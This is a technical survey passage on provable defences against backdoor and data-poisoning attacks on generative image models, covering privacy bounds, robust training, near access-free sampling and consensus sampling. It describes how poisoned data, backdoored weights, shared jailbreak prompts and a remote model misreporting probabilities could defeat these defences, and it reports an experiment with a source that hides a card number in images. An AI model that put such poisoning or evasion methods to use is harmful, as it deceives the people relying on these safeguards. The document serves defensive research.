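The probability in all these bounds covers both the random choices made in training and the sampler's noise, but a developer usually trains once and releases one set of weights. An average of 2.2% could mean that one training run in 45 yields a model that always produces harm on the trigger, while the other runs yield models that never do. For a single release, the average guarantees only that at most 4.4% of runs yield a model whose triggered risk exceeds one half.

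The attacker must also fix the trigger before the training noise is drawn, because someone who obtains the weights can search for a trigger that works on them. The definition still applies to the event "some permitted trigger works", but $\rho_0$ then becomes the probability that some permitted trigger works on a clean-trained model, which may be close to 1.

The defender also cannot measure $\rho_0$ directly without the clean data or the trigger, and has neither. The group bound therefore assumes, as shard voting does, that the trigger does not mislead models trained on clean data.

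### The price in image quality

Work on private image generation commonly uses values of $\varepsilon$ up to 10, according to *From Easy to Hard++* (2026). Its method, FETA-Pro, reached the following FIDs on four image data sets:

| Training | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, $\varepsilon=10$ | 2.5 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| Same method without noise | 1.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

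Privacy made the FID two to three times as high, but classifiers trained on the generated images lost at most 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. At $\varepsilon=1$, PDP-Diffusion, which also trains on public images, had FIDs between 8.9 and 17.2. At $\varepsilon=10$, a single change can multiply the risk by up to about 22,000. If $\rho_0=10^{-6}$, the pure-privacy bound for the models behind the $\varepsilon=10$ quality figures would therefore be vacuous at two changes.

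There is less evidence for models close to bridges. *StraightDP* (2026) trains rectified-flow models, which carry noise to data along nearly straight paths, at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Its controlled experiments generate handwritten digits, mostly through a compressed code of 32 numbers. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) comes closer to a bridge task. It trains diffusion models to produce images sharper than blurred versions that it treats as public, with $\varepsilon=8$ for animal faces and $\varepsilon=0.5$ for bedrooms. On the animal faces, a model trained without privacy had a much lower FID than all the others.

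Treating the blurred image as public also means that neighbouring data sets must agree on every blurred image and may differ only in what the blur hides. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who replaces a sharp image with a harmful one that has the same blurred version, but not one who stamps a patch on the blurred input, as in the attacks on bridge models.

Diffusion models also seem to come closer than GANs, an older type of generator, to the maximum influence that a given $\varepsilon$ permits. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) tests whether an observer can tell that a particular image was in the training set. The tests did little better than chance on GANs at moderate values of $\varepsilon$ up to 10, but still worked to some extent on diffusion models at $\varepsilon=1$. The paper attributes this to denoising training, which uses each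 image many times and so makes the model more sensitive to it. Both types stay within their proved limits, so the group bound holds for both, but it is likely to be closer to the actual influence for diffusion models.

### Using the sampler's own noise

If the sampler itself supplied the randomness, the guarantee would not depend on a lucky training run. Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, study a diffusion sampler that uses no network trained on the private data, because nobody can compute how strongly a trained network depends on one example. At each step, the sampler computes a weighted sum of the training images. An image gets more weight if adding noise to it would be more likely to produce the current noisy image. They limit each image's contribution to length $C$, so changing one of $n$ images moves the average contribution by at most $2C/n$.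 The noise that the sampler already adds at each step then hides this change.

Full use of the data at every step gives poor privacy, so Cheng and colleagues draw a random block of $B$ images for each output and keep it for all the steps. Drawing a new block at every step made the emerging picture change its content repeatedly. Reusing one block also yields a simple bound on backdoors. A block contains at least one of $m$ poisoned images with probability at most $mB/n$, and otherwise the sampler sees only clean images. Hence

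$$\text{triggered risk}\le p+\frac{mB}{n},$$

where $p$ is the average risk with a clean block on the same triggered start. With $B=25$, $n=50{,}000$ and $m=20$, the attacker gains at most one percentage point. The probability now ranges over a fresh draw for every output, and the bound holds for any trigger and any $U$.

Image quality limits this approach too. Replacing a neural denoiser with the unclipped version of this one during the noisiest steps changed the final image only 0.11 times as much as redrawing the noise in those steps, on a measure of semantic similarity. In the last, least noisy steps, the replacement changed the image 8.9 times as much as redrawing the noise did. Cheng and colleagues therefore pass the half-finished image to a public neural denoiser, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee as long as this second network is independent of the private data. A bound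 on harmful outputs also requires that the network's weights be free of backdoors.

### Smoothing over training sets

The bounds so far do not cover the trigger's effect on a model trained on clean data. Randomising the test input as well as the training covers this effect for triggers of limited size. The approach comes from RAB, a method for classifiers by Weber and colleagues (2023). RAB adds Gaussian noise to all the training images and to the test image, and averages the predictions of models trained on differently noised copies of the training images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses RAB as a point of comparison.

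The proof treats the training set and the test image as one vector. If an attacker changes $m$ training images by a distance of at most $a$ each and adds a trigger of length $|r|$ to the test image, the vector moves by at most $\sqrt{ma^2+|r|^2}$. The Neyman–Pearson argument then applies with this distance divided by the noise level $\sigma$. For $m=100$ and $a=|r|=1$, the distance is about 10, so $\sigma$ must also be roughly 10. That is ten times the difference between a black and a white pixel, and noise this strong would leave nothing to learn from in the images.

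*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) combines different kinds of randomness by tracking the full range of privacy pairs $(\varepsilon, \delta)$. A procedure's privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest $\delta$ for which the procedure satisfies differential privacy at each $\varepsilon$. Standard software can compute the profile of a sequence of steps, even if one step is DP-SGD and another adds noise to the test image.

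For a classifier, let $p_1$ be a lower limit on the probability of the most likely class and $p_2$ an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The prediction is safe if

$$\max_\varepsilon e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)+\max_\varepsilon e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)>1 .$$

The first term is a lower limit on the winner's probability after the attack. The second is a lower limit on the probability that the answer is anything other than the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner is still more probable than the runner-up.

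A generator needs only one side of this argument. Let $\delta_m$ be the profile for $m$ changes to the data together with a trigger of bounded length. It follows directly from the definition that

$$\text{triggered risk}\le\min_\varepsilon\left[e^{\varepsilon}p+\delta_m(\varepsilon)\right],$$

where $p$ is now the risk of a clean-trained model on the clean input with added noise. If both sources of randomness are Gaussian, their effects combine like the sides of a right triangle. With $m\mu=2.68$, as in the table for ten changes, and a trigger as long as the standard deviation of the input noise, the total is $\sqrt{2.68^2+1}\approx2.86$. The bound rises only from 1.9% to 2.9%. The noise on the input must still be comparable to the trigger, so large patches remain out of reach, as they were with input noise alone.

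DP-SGD chooses examples at random for each step, and the calculation has to account for this. If an attacker inserts 100 examples and each enters a step with probability 0.00256, about 77% of the steps contain none of them. Saxena and colleagues therefore compare the noise distribution from clean training with a mixture of distributions, one for each number of inserted examples that could enter the step. They analyze each combination of insertions and deletions separately, for a total of $m+1$ cases. They also found that an earlier certificate by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) did not account for the larger shift that several poisoned examples cause together, and they derived a corrected version for comparison. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, the new calculation certified more than the earlier type, but it requires training many models to estimate the class probabilities.

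In their experiments, a noise level of $\sigma$ with sampling probability $\gamma$ behaved almost like a noise level of $\sigma/\gamma$ on the full data set. This favours large data sets, because $\gamma$ falls as the data grow, while the number of examples that an attacker needs may hardly change. For example, with 100 million images, an average of 1,000 per step, 100,000 steps and $\sigma=2$, the approximation gives $\mu\approx0.0016$, and 250 insertions would raise a risk from one in a million to less than one in 100,000.

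Limiting each example's influence in this way adds a lot of noise to the gradients. The sum of 1,000 shortened gradients has a length of at most $1{,}000\,C$. In a network with 100 million weights, the noise at each step has a length of about $20{,}000\,C$, at least 20 times as much. Many steps average out part of this noise, but we can't tell from the formula whether the resulting images would be any good.

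Saxena and colleagues also fit sharding into the same scheme by viewing it as a random choice among $k$ models. If input noise alone has the profile $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$, sharding and noise together have the profile

$$\frac mk+\left(1-\frac mk\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

For a generator, this extends the earlier bound of $p+m/k$ to cases where the trigger also affects clean models.

### Rose and Oprea's certificate

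Rose and Oprea describe the attacker with a threat vector of four entries: the number $m$ of training examples changed, the largest change $a$ to any example's features, the largest change to any label, and the largest change $|r|$ to the test input. The attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete them. Earlier methods typically used only part of this information. RAB keeps every poisoned example and relies on noise, while plain bagging (training on random samples of the data) assumes that one poisoned example can control a model.

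The defence combines bagging with added noise. For each model, it draws a bag of $b$ examples from the $n$ available, adds noise to the features and optionally to the labels, and trains the model on the result. It also adds noise to the test image. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average probability across its models. The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

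The certification step compares the randomised clean data with the randomised poisoned data through f-divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio, and total variation and KL are examples. There are $n^b$ possible bags, so a direct calculation is out of reach. Rose and Oprea pair each bag of clean data with the bag of poisoned data that uses the same positions. By convexity, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence between the pairs. With Gaussian noise, each pair's divergence depends only on the number $s$ of poisoned examples in the bag, and $s$ follows a binomial distribution. This leaves a short sum:

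$$D\le\sum_{s=0}^{b}\Pr[s]\;D_{\text{Gauss}}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{a^2s+|r|^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $D_{\text{Gauss}}(v)$ is the divergence between two standard Gaussians at distance $v$.

Consider bags of 100 from 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned, with $a=\sigma=1$. About 37% of the bags contain no poison. The resulting limits on total variation are:

| Defence and attack | Limit on total variation | Lead needed for a certificate |
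|---|---|---|
| Bagging without noise | 0.63 | impossible |
| Bagging with noise, no trigger at test time | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Bagging with noise, trigger of length 1 | 0.50 | impossible |

The winner can lose as much probability as the limit allows, and the runner-up can gain as much, so the winner is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its lead is at least twice the limit. The trigger is harder to defend against than the poisoned examples because every model receives it as input, whereas many models are trained without any poisoned examples.

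Total variation gives a loose bound. In the last step, Rose and Oprea find the probabilities of the winner, the runner-up and everything else that are worst for the winner while satisfying all the divergence limits. If the winner is still ahead, they certify the prediction. They get the sharpest results from "hockey-stick" divergences. A hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of $P(A)-\beta Q(A)$ over all events $A$. At $\beta=e^\varepsilon$ this is the quantity in a privacy profile, so the two 2026 certificates measure the same quantity.

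On a two-class version of MNIST, with changes of length at most 1 to both the training and test images, RAB certified practically nothing once the attacker poisoned more than 0.5% of the data. The new method still certified the correct answer for more than 45% of test images at 2%. When the attacker could change features and labels but not the test image, certificates on this task covered up to 3.5% poisoned data. Adding noise to labels helped only in two-class problems, and adding it to images helped only against very small changes. On the full MNIST, image noise substantially raised the certified share of poisoned data when changes were limited to $a=1$, but at $a=2$ the result was almost the same as for bagging without noise.

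### From class labels to generated images

Rose and Oprea certify classifiers. A generator has no winning class, but that part is easy to replace, since a hockey-stick limit bounds the risk directly:

$$P(U)\le\beta\,Q(U)+\sup_A\left[P(A)-\beta\,Q(A)\right].$$

A generator could also sample from one randomly trained model instead of taking a vote. This satisfies the bound on average over training runs, but estimating $Q(U)$ still requires several runs.

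The noise on the training images is harder to replace. A classifier can learn the right label from a noisy image, but a generator learns to reproduce its training images, including the noise. For a bridge model, the counterpart of a label is the output image, which an attacker can replace completely. Changing every value in a 128 × 128 colour image by 1 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 222, far more than any usable amount of noise could hide. Subsampling would then have to provide nearly all the protection. For 99% of the bags to contain none of ten poisoned pairs, each bag can hold only about a thousandth of the data, so each model would train on very little data, as it would with sharding.

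### Robust training losses

Robust statistics offers a less demanding way to limit influence. The training procedure gives less weight to examples that do not fit the rest, rather than hiding each example's contribution with noise. Schwank, McCormack and Drton (2025), in *Robust Score Matching*, prove a result of this kind against an attacker who may arbitrarily alter a limited number of observations.

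Schwank and colleagues study exponential families, in which the score is a linear function of the parameters $\theta$. Fitting the score requires only two averages over the data, a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $g$, and the estimate is $\Gamma^{-1}g$. They divide the observations into blocks, compute both averages within each block, and take the geometric median of the block results, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. If nine block averages are close to 5 and an attacker moves the tenth to 1,000, the mean rises to about 104.5 while the median stays near 5. Taking the median of each matrix entry separately could produce a loss without a minimum. The geometric median avoids this because it is always a weighted average of the block results.

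The concentration theorem tolerates more corrupted observations as the required confidence increases. At one setting of its constants, it tolerates 29 corrupted observations with a failure probability of 0.001. Tolerating 250 makes the error limit about 2.6 times as large, provided there are enough observations for the additional blocks. For a fixed number of corrupted observations, the error limit falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the total number of observations.

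In such a model, a limit on the parameter error also limits the error in the score on triggered inputs. At any point $x$, the score error is at most the parameter error times a known factor that depends on $x$. If the parameters are within 0.01 of the truth and the factor is 10, the score is off by at most 0.1, whether or not $x$ contains a trigger. This argument does not extend to the denoising networks in diffusion models, because they are not linear in their weights and many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well.

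*Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (Li and Dong, 2026) trains neural diffusion models with losses that give less weight to examples with large errors. The usual loss on one example at one noise level is a weighted squared error $\ell$, which equals the KL divergence between two Gaussians, the correct denoising step and the network's. Replacing KL with the squared Hellinger distance changes the loss to $4(1-e^{-\ell/4})$, which multiplies the example's usual gradient by $e^{-\ell/4}$. An example with $\ell=0.1$ keeps 98% of its weight, one with $\ell=4$ keeps 37%, and one with $\ell=20$ keeps less than 1%. A second variant, based on the negative exponential divergence (NED), reduces the weight of large errors slightly more.

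Li and Dong corrupted a share of the CIFAR-10 training images with patches of noise, blur, speckles or changes in contrast. At 30% corruption, the FID over three training runs averaged 93.0 for the usual loss, 91.9 for Hellinger and 77.5 for NED. The standard deviations were between 20 and 34, so three runs are not enough to establish NED's advantage. The corruption was also random, with no trigger linked to a chosen output. Li and Dong do not determine the method's breakdown point, the share of bad data at which it can fail completely.

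A backdoor can survive such a loss if its trigger is rare, because few or no clean examples then counteract the poisoned ones. In the earlier example of a trigger with a natural frequency of one in a million, giving each poisoned example a hundredth of the normal weight would reduce their weighted share of triggered examples only from 99.9% to 91%. If the trigger never occurs naturally, that share stays at 100% for any positive weight. The average fit over all the data hardly changes in either case.

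Each example's weight also depends on the network's current error on it. A poisoned example has little weight while the network gets it wrong, but as soon as the network begins to learn the backdoor, the error falls and the weight returns towards 1. The reweighting may delay the backdoor or, if the initial error is large enough, prevent it, but no theorem shows which will happen. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its noise limits each example's effect on the parameters, and therefore on the network's output for every rare input.

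### An honest training run

All these methods require the defender to do the training or, in Cheng and colleagues' method, the sampling from the data. A malicious trainer can claim $\varepsilon=1$ and add no noise, and a user who receives only the weights cannot tell from them whether the trainer added noise or drew the bags at random.

Privately fine-tuning a downloaded model also gives no guarantee against a backdoor already in its weights. *DP-SAPF* (2026) starts from public models, including two official versions of Stable Diffusion, and adapts them to sensitive images. The privacy guarantee covers the images used for fine-tuning but not the data or procedure used to produce the public weights. In the group bound, $\rho_0$ is the risk after fine-tuning those weights on clean data. If a backdoor in the downloaded weights survives this fine-tuning with a triggered risk of 1, the bound is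 vacuous even at $m=0$.

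## Sampling only where several models agree

A defender who can't control how models are trained can still compare the finished models. If the models come from independent sources and only a few carry a backdoor, an output that only one of them would produce is suspicious. The defender can compare the probabilities that the models assign to an output. Unlike plurality voting, this works even if no two models ever generate the same output.

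### Near access-freeness

The idea comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted developers to be able to train on protected works and still prove that the model will almost never reproduce them. For each protected work $C$, they compare the model $p$ with a "safe" model that never had access to $C$. They call $p$ near access-free on the prompt $x$ if, for every $C$,

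$$D_\infty\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\mathrm{safe}_C(\cdot|x)\big)\le\kappa ,$$

where $D_\infty$ is the maximum divergence, now measured in bits. At $\kappa=3$, the model is at most eight times as likely to copy $C$ as a model that never saw it.

Training one safe model per work would cost too much, so Vyas and colleagues split the data into two halves and train a model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. If each work occurs in only one half, one of the two models never saw it. They then combine the two:

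$$p(y|x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y|x),\,q_2(y|x)\}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\min\{q_1(y|x),\,q_2(y|x)\}.$$

Here $Z$ is the overlap of the two models, or 1 minus their total variation distance. Since $p$ is at most $q_1/Z$ and at most $q_2/Z$, the combined model assigns any output at most $1/Z$ times the probability that the safe model does.

Suppose $q_1$ reproduces one protected work half the time, $q_2$ reproduces a different protected work half the time, and both otherwise sample from the same harmless distribution. The minimum of their probabilities is zero for each work, so the combined model never outputs either. The overlap is 0.5, so the theorem allows a factor of 2.

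If a work may occur in up to $m$ examples, $m+1$ shards are enough, because $m$ examples can fall in at most $m$ shards. The same is true for a data poisoner with a budget of $m$ examples. At least one of the $m+1$ models is clean, and on a triggered input the combined model's risk is at most the clean model's risk on that input divided by the overlap.

### CP-k on diffusion models

Computing $Z$ requires summing over all possible outputs. Vyas and colleagues avoid this with a sampler called CP-k. It draws an output $y$ from a model $p$ trained on all the data and keeps it only if $\log_2\big(p(y|x)/q_i(y|x)\big)\le\kappa$ for every $q_i$. Otherwise it draws again. One attempt returns $y$ with probability at most $2^\kappa q_i(y|x)$, so if an attempt succeeds with probability $\nu$, the final divergence from each $q_i$ is at most $\kappa+\log_2(1/\nu)$. With $\kappa=5$ and $\nu=0.5$ this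 is 6 bits, so CP-k is at most 64 times as likely as any $q_i$ to produce a given output.

For a diffusion model, even the probability of a single image is hard to compute, because many denoising paths end in the same image. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare whole paths $x_J,\dots,x_0$ from noise to image. All the models start from the same Gaussian, which cancels, and the comparison becomes a sum over steps:

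$$\log\frac{p(\text{path})}{q(\text{path})}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\frac{p(x_{j-1}|x_j)}{q(x_{j-1}|x_j)} .$$

Each step is Gaussian. If both models use the same variance $v_j$ and their means are $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$, the step contributes

$$\frac{|x_{j-1}-\mu_q|^2-|x_{j-1}-\mu_p|^2}{2v_j}$$

in natural logarithms. The average of this under $p$ is $|\mu_p-\mu_q|^2/(2v_j)$, which is the KL divergence of the step. A bound on the paths also holds for the finished images, since each path determines its image.

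Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two photographs to CIFAR-10, enough to make up about 2% of the data, and treated them as copyrighted. Each half of the data contained only one of the photographs. The model trained on all the data reproduced both. Its log-ratios fell into two separate groups, one for the copies and one for ordinary images. A threshold of 500 bits, which lies between the groups, rejected 3.5% of samples. None of 2,000 samples from the filtered model was a copy, so the true rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence.

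The proved bound is much weaker than this measurement, since 500 bits allow an output's probability to rise by a factor of more than $10^{150}$. Vyas and colleagues argue that the bound may still exclude exact copies. A typical CIFAR-10 image has a probability of about $2^{-7680}$ under a good model, and multiplying this by $2^{501}$ still gives less than $2^{-7000}$. The argument fails for a harmful set $U$ that contains very many images. For example, if the clean risk is one in a million, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

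### Copying that the definition permits

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still copy its training data word for word. In his first construction, the training procedure stores each work under a summary of its ideas, and the model returns the work when a prompt matches the summary, even if the prompt contains none of the protected wording.

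Suppose the data is split in two and only one model, $q_1$, is trained on the work. On the matching prompt, $q_1$ returns the work with probability 1, and the other model returns it by chance with probability, say, $10^{-12}$. The minimum of the two probabilities is $10^{-12}$ at the work and zero everywhere else, so after division by $Z=10^{-12}$ the combined model returns the work every time. The theorem still holds, because its bound is a factor of $10^{12}$ times a probability of $10^{-12}$, which is 1.

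This objection applies fully to backdoors. A trigger is a prompt that matches something in the poisoned data, so the same argument holds with "harmful image" in place of "protected work". One backdoored model and one clean one would combine into a model that always produces the harmful image on the trigger. This happens because dividing by $Z$ forces the combined model to return something even when the two models have almost nothing in common. CP-k does not solve the problem either, and Cohen notes that it may never finish on such a prompt.

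Cohen's second construction keeps $\kappa$ small on every prompt. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, while the near access-free model answers prompt number $j$ with a coin slightly biased towards the $j$-th bit of the training data. At $\kappa=0.1$, the favoured side can come up with probability up to 0.536. At that bias, repeating a prompt about 1,000 times reveals its bit with 99% confidence, so a user who does this for every prompt can recover the whole data set.

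Only part of this second objection matters for harmful outputs. For every $U$, each answer still has at most 1.07 times the risk of the safe model's answer. But the bound does not cover harm that someone assembles from many answers, none of which is in $U$. The risk from each answer also accumulates over repeated attempts. Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on text-to-image models protected by a variant of CP-k, in which repeated attempts raised the chance of a copy from 0.40% to 13.64% with an ordinary caption and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. This variant kept a fixed share of the samples instead of using a fixed threshold, so the CP-k theorem does not apply to it directly.

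### Consensus sampling

The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* abstains when it finds too little agreement. Its inputs are $k$ models, a number $s$ of them that the defender assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. The defender does not need to know which models are safe. For a given prompt, each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
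2. Compute the probability of $y$ under all $k$ models and sort these from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$.
3. Return $y$ with probability
$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_{i}(y)},$$
and otherwise go to the next round.

After $R$ unsuccessful rounds, the algorithm abstains.

Let $k=3$ and $s=2$. If the models give $y$ probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, the two smallest average 0.009 and all three average 0.010, so the algorithm accepts $y$ with probability $0.009/0.010$, or 90%. If a backdoored model gives a harmful output probability 0.9 and the other two each give it one in a million, the acceptance probability is about 3.3 in a million.

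The proof is short. Step 1 produces $y$ with a probability equal to the denominator in step 3. The denominator cancels, so one round returns $y$ with probability

$$g(y)=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y).$$

Let $Z=\sum_y g(y)$ be the probability that a round returns anything at all. For $k=2$ and $s=1$, this is the overlap that Vyas and colleagues use. The rounds are independent, so

$$\Pr[\text{abstain}]=(1-Z)^R .$$

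For the risk, take any group $S$ of $s$ models. At each $y$, the $s$ smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities that the models in $S$ assign to $y$. Summing over all $y$ in $U$ shows that one round returns a harmful output with probability at most the average risk of $S$. Over $R$ rounds this probability grows at most $R$-fold:

$$\boxed{\ \text{risk}\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U).\ }$$

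This holds for every $U$ and every $S$, including the set of the $s$ safest models. It assumes nothing about the other $k-s$ models, which may have any weights.

The defender also needs a limit on abstention that an attacker can't defeat. Let $\omega$ be the overlap of the safe models, meaning the sum over all $y$ of the smallest probability that any of them assigns to $y$. If more than half the models are safe, then $Z\ge\omega/s$. At any $y$, only $k-s$ models have probabilities outside the $s$ smallest, so any group of $k-s+1$ safe models includes at least one whose probability is among the $s$ smallest. This means $p_{(s)}(y)$ is at least the smallest probability in that group. Summing over $y$ and dividing by $s$ gives the result.

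With $k=3$, $s=2$ and an overlap of 0.2, $Z$ is at least 0.1. If the two safe models have an average risk of one in a million, the risk over 20 rounds is at most 0.00002, and the abstention rate is at most $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Summing the rounds exactly replaces the factor $R$ in the risk bound with $(1-(1-Z)^R)/Z$, which is never more than $1/Z$.

| Rounds ($R$) | Risk limit from the theorem | Risk limit if $Z\ge0.1$ | Abstention at most |
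|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.000005 | 0.0000041 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.0000088 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.0000099 | 0.5% |

The third column needs the overlap assumption, while the second does not.

No other sampler has a better worst-case trade-off. In particular, a sampler that never abstains cannot guarantee that its probabilities stay within a factor smaller than $1/Z$ of the safe models' average. If its distribution differs from $g(y)/Z$, it must give some output $y$ more than $g(y)/Z$, because both distributions sum to 1. The safe models may happen to be the $s$ that give $y$ the least probability, in which case their average is $g(y)$ and the sampler exceeds it by a factor of more than $1/Z$.

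### How many models an attacker must corrupt

The risk bound fails only if fewer than $s$ models are safe on the prompt, so an attacker has to plant the backdoor in more than $k-s$ models, or at least two when $k=3$ and $s=2$. The backdoored models must also agree on the output. If two of the three always return the same harmful image on the trigger, each round returns it with probability one half, and the algorithm returns it within four rounds 94% of the time. If they return different harmful images, only one model gives each image a large probability, and the algorithm almost always abstains.

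A smaller $s$ makes the risk bound easier to satisfy. At $s=1$ a single clean model is enough, but then one corrupted model can force abstention by giving zero probability to everything the others produce.

Consensus sampling also strengthens the bound for sharded training data. Choosing a shard model at random required 5,000 models to limit the attacker's gain to 0.1% at $m=5$. With consensus sampling, 11 are enough, because at least six are clean. The triggered risk is then at most $R$ times the average risk of those six on the triggered input. However, the output distributions of the six clean models must overlap.

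Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. The same poisoned web pages can end up in several companies' training data, and two image generators fine-tuned from one public model would both inherit its backdoors.

Jailbreaks weaken the assumption further. An attacker who wants a backdoor in several models has to tamper with the training of each, but some jailbreak prompts work on many models, whoever trained them. On such a prompt, fewer than $s$ models may be safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* therefore concludes that the algorithm may be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks, at least until individual models resist jailbreaks better.

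### The Janus-Pro experiment

The paper tests the algorithm on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as sequences of discrete tokens and can therefore compute the probability of each sequence. The harmful outputs were ordinary-looking images that hid a 20-digit credit card number. Two of the three sources sampled normally from Janus-Pro, and the third encoded the number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that the third source generated.

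The table shows the results for 30 prompts with $s=2$. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Abstention | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, $R=1$ | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, $R=2$ | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, $R=3$ | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, $R=4$ | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

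The 33% follows from the design, since one source in three was harmful. The paper calls the experiment a sanity check rather than a benchmark because the harmful source was deliberately simple. It gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to every other, which made its outputs as conspicuous as possible.

The overlap was also ideal, because both safe sources were the same model and assigned identical probabilities. With the third source's probability at zero, the two smallest probabilities average half of Janus-Pro's, so $Z$ is one half. The theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, all within the measured intervals. The experiment confirms the formula on real image tokens, but it provides no evidence that two separately trained image models overlap enough.

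### Reliable Consensus Sampling

A system is less useful when it abstains often. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an output. It runs the same $R$ rounds but stores every rejected candidate with its acceptance probability. If all rounds fail, it begins a "trace phase". This phase takes the candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to $s$ of them, and returns the one whose $k-s$ largest model probabilities have the greatest sum.

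The paper claims that the risk is at most $k$ times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. Its proof first establishes

$$\text{risk}\le R\,\mu+(1-Z)^R\rho ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho$ is the probability that the trace phase returns a harmful output. This step is correct. The proof then lets $R$ grow with a security parameter, as cryptographers do, so that $(1-Z)^R$ becomes negligible. To replace $R\mu$ with $k\mu$, however, it also requires that $R$ be at most $k$.

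These two requirements conflict for any realistic number of models. With three models, $R$ is at most 3, and at $Z=0.1$ the factor that is supposed to be negligible is $0.9^3$, or 0.73. Reducing it to one in a million takes 132 rounds, which requires at least 132 models. This also assumes that $Z$ does not shrink as models are added, but the proof shows only that $Z$ is positive. The paper does not bound $\rho$ either. Its appendix compares the probabilities of accepting a harmful and a harmless answer, which does not limit what the trace phase returns.

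The gap matters in the earlier example, where two clean models overlap by 0.2 and have a risk of one in a million, and a third model always returns one harmful image. With $R=3$, there is a 23% chance that all three rounds fail and that at least two of them drew the harmful image. The trace phase then keeps two candidates, at least one of which is that image. Since $k-s=1$, it returns the candidate with the largest single probability, which is the harmful image, to which the third model gives probability 1. The risk is therefore at least 23%, while the claimed bound is 0.000003 plus a negligible amount.

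The experiments seem to show the opposite, with a "safe rate" of 77% on average compared with 13% for ordinary consensus sampling. This rate is the share of responses that came from a safe model, and the paper explains that abstentions reduce it. If the published rates are shares of all requests, we can subtract to find how often each method returned an output from an unsafe model:

| Setting | Consensus sampling abstained | Consensus sampling, unsafe source | Reliable Consensus Sampling, unsafe source |
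|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 71.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 72.5% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 83.0% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

By this count, the new method returned outputs from unsafe models about twice as often in two of the settings and 1.6 times as often in the third. The unsafe models were simulated by altering language models' probabilities, and their outputs were not necessarily harmful. The abstention rates still point to a real problem, but removing abstention removes the reason the risk bound holds.

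### Requirements for diffusion and bridge models

Consensus sampling needs the probability of each candidate under every model. For diffusion models, the defender can use path probabilities, as Vyas and colleagues did, if all the models work in the same image space with the same noise levels. Two models that compress images with different encoders do not satisfy this condition. Every step, including the last, must also add noise, because two different models almost never share a path under a deterministic sampler.

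The same calculation works for bridge models with Gaussian steps. All the models start from the same input image, so the starting term cancels again. Every model also receives the trigger, and the bound still requires $s$ of them to be safe on the triggered image.

The defender has to do the sampling and compute the probabilities itself. Suppose a corrupted model runs on someone else's server, which always returns a harmful image and reports its probability as one in a million, matching the two clean models. Because the probabilities agree, the algorithm accepts the image every time it draws that image. This attack is impossible if the defender downloads the weights and samples with its own random numbers.

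Overlap is a much harder requirement, because small differences between models accumulate as outputs get longer. In one synthetic test, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* used two safe sources of 64-bit strings. Each bit had a 0.50 probability of being 1 in one source and 0.52 in the other, which gives an overlap of about 87%. With the same probabilities, the overlap would fall to about 5% for strings of 10,000 bits and 0.006% for strings of 40,000 bits.

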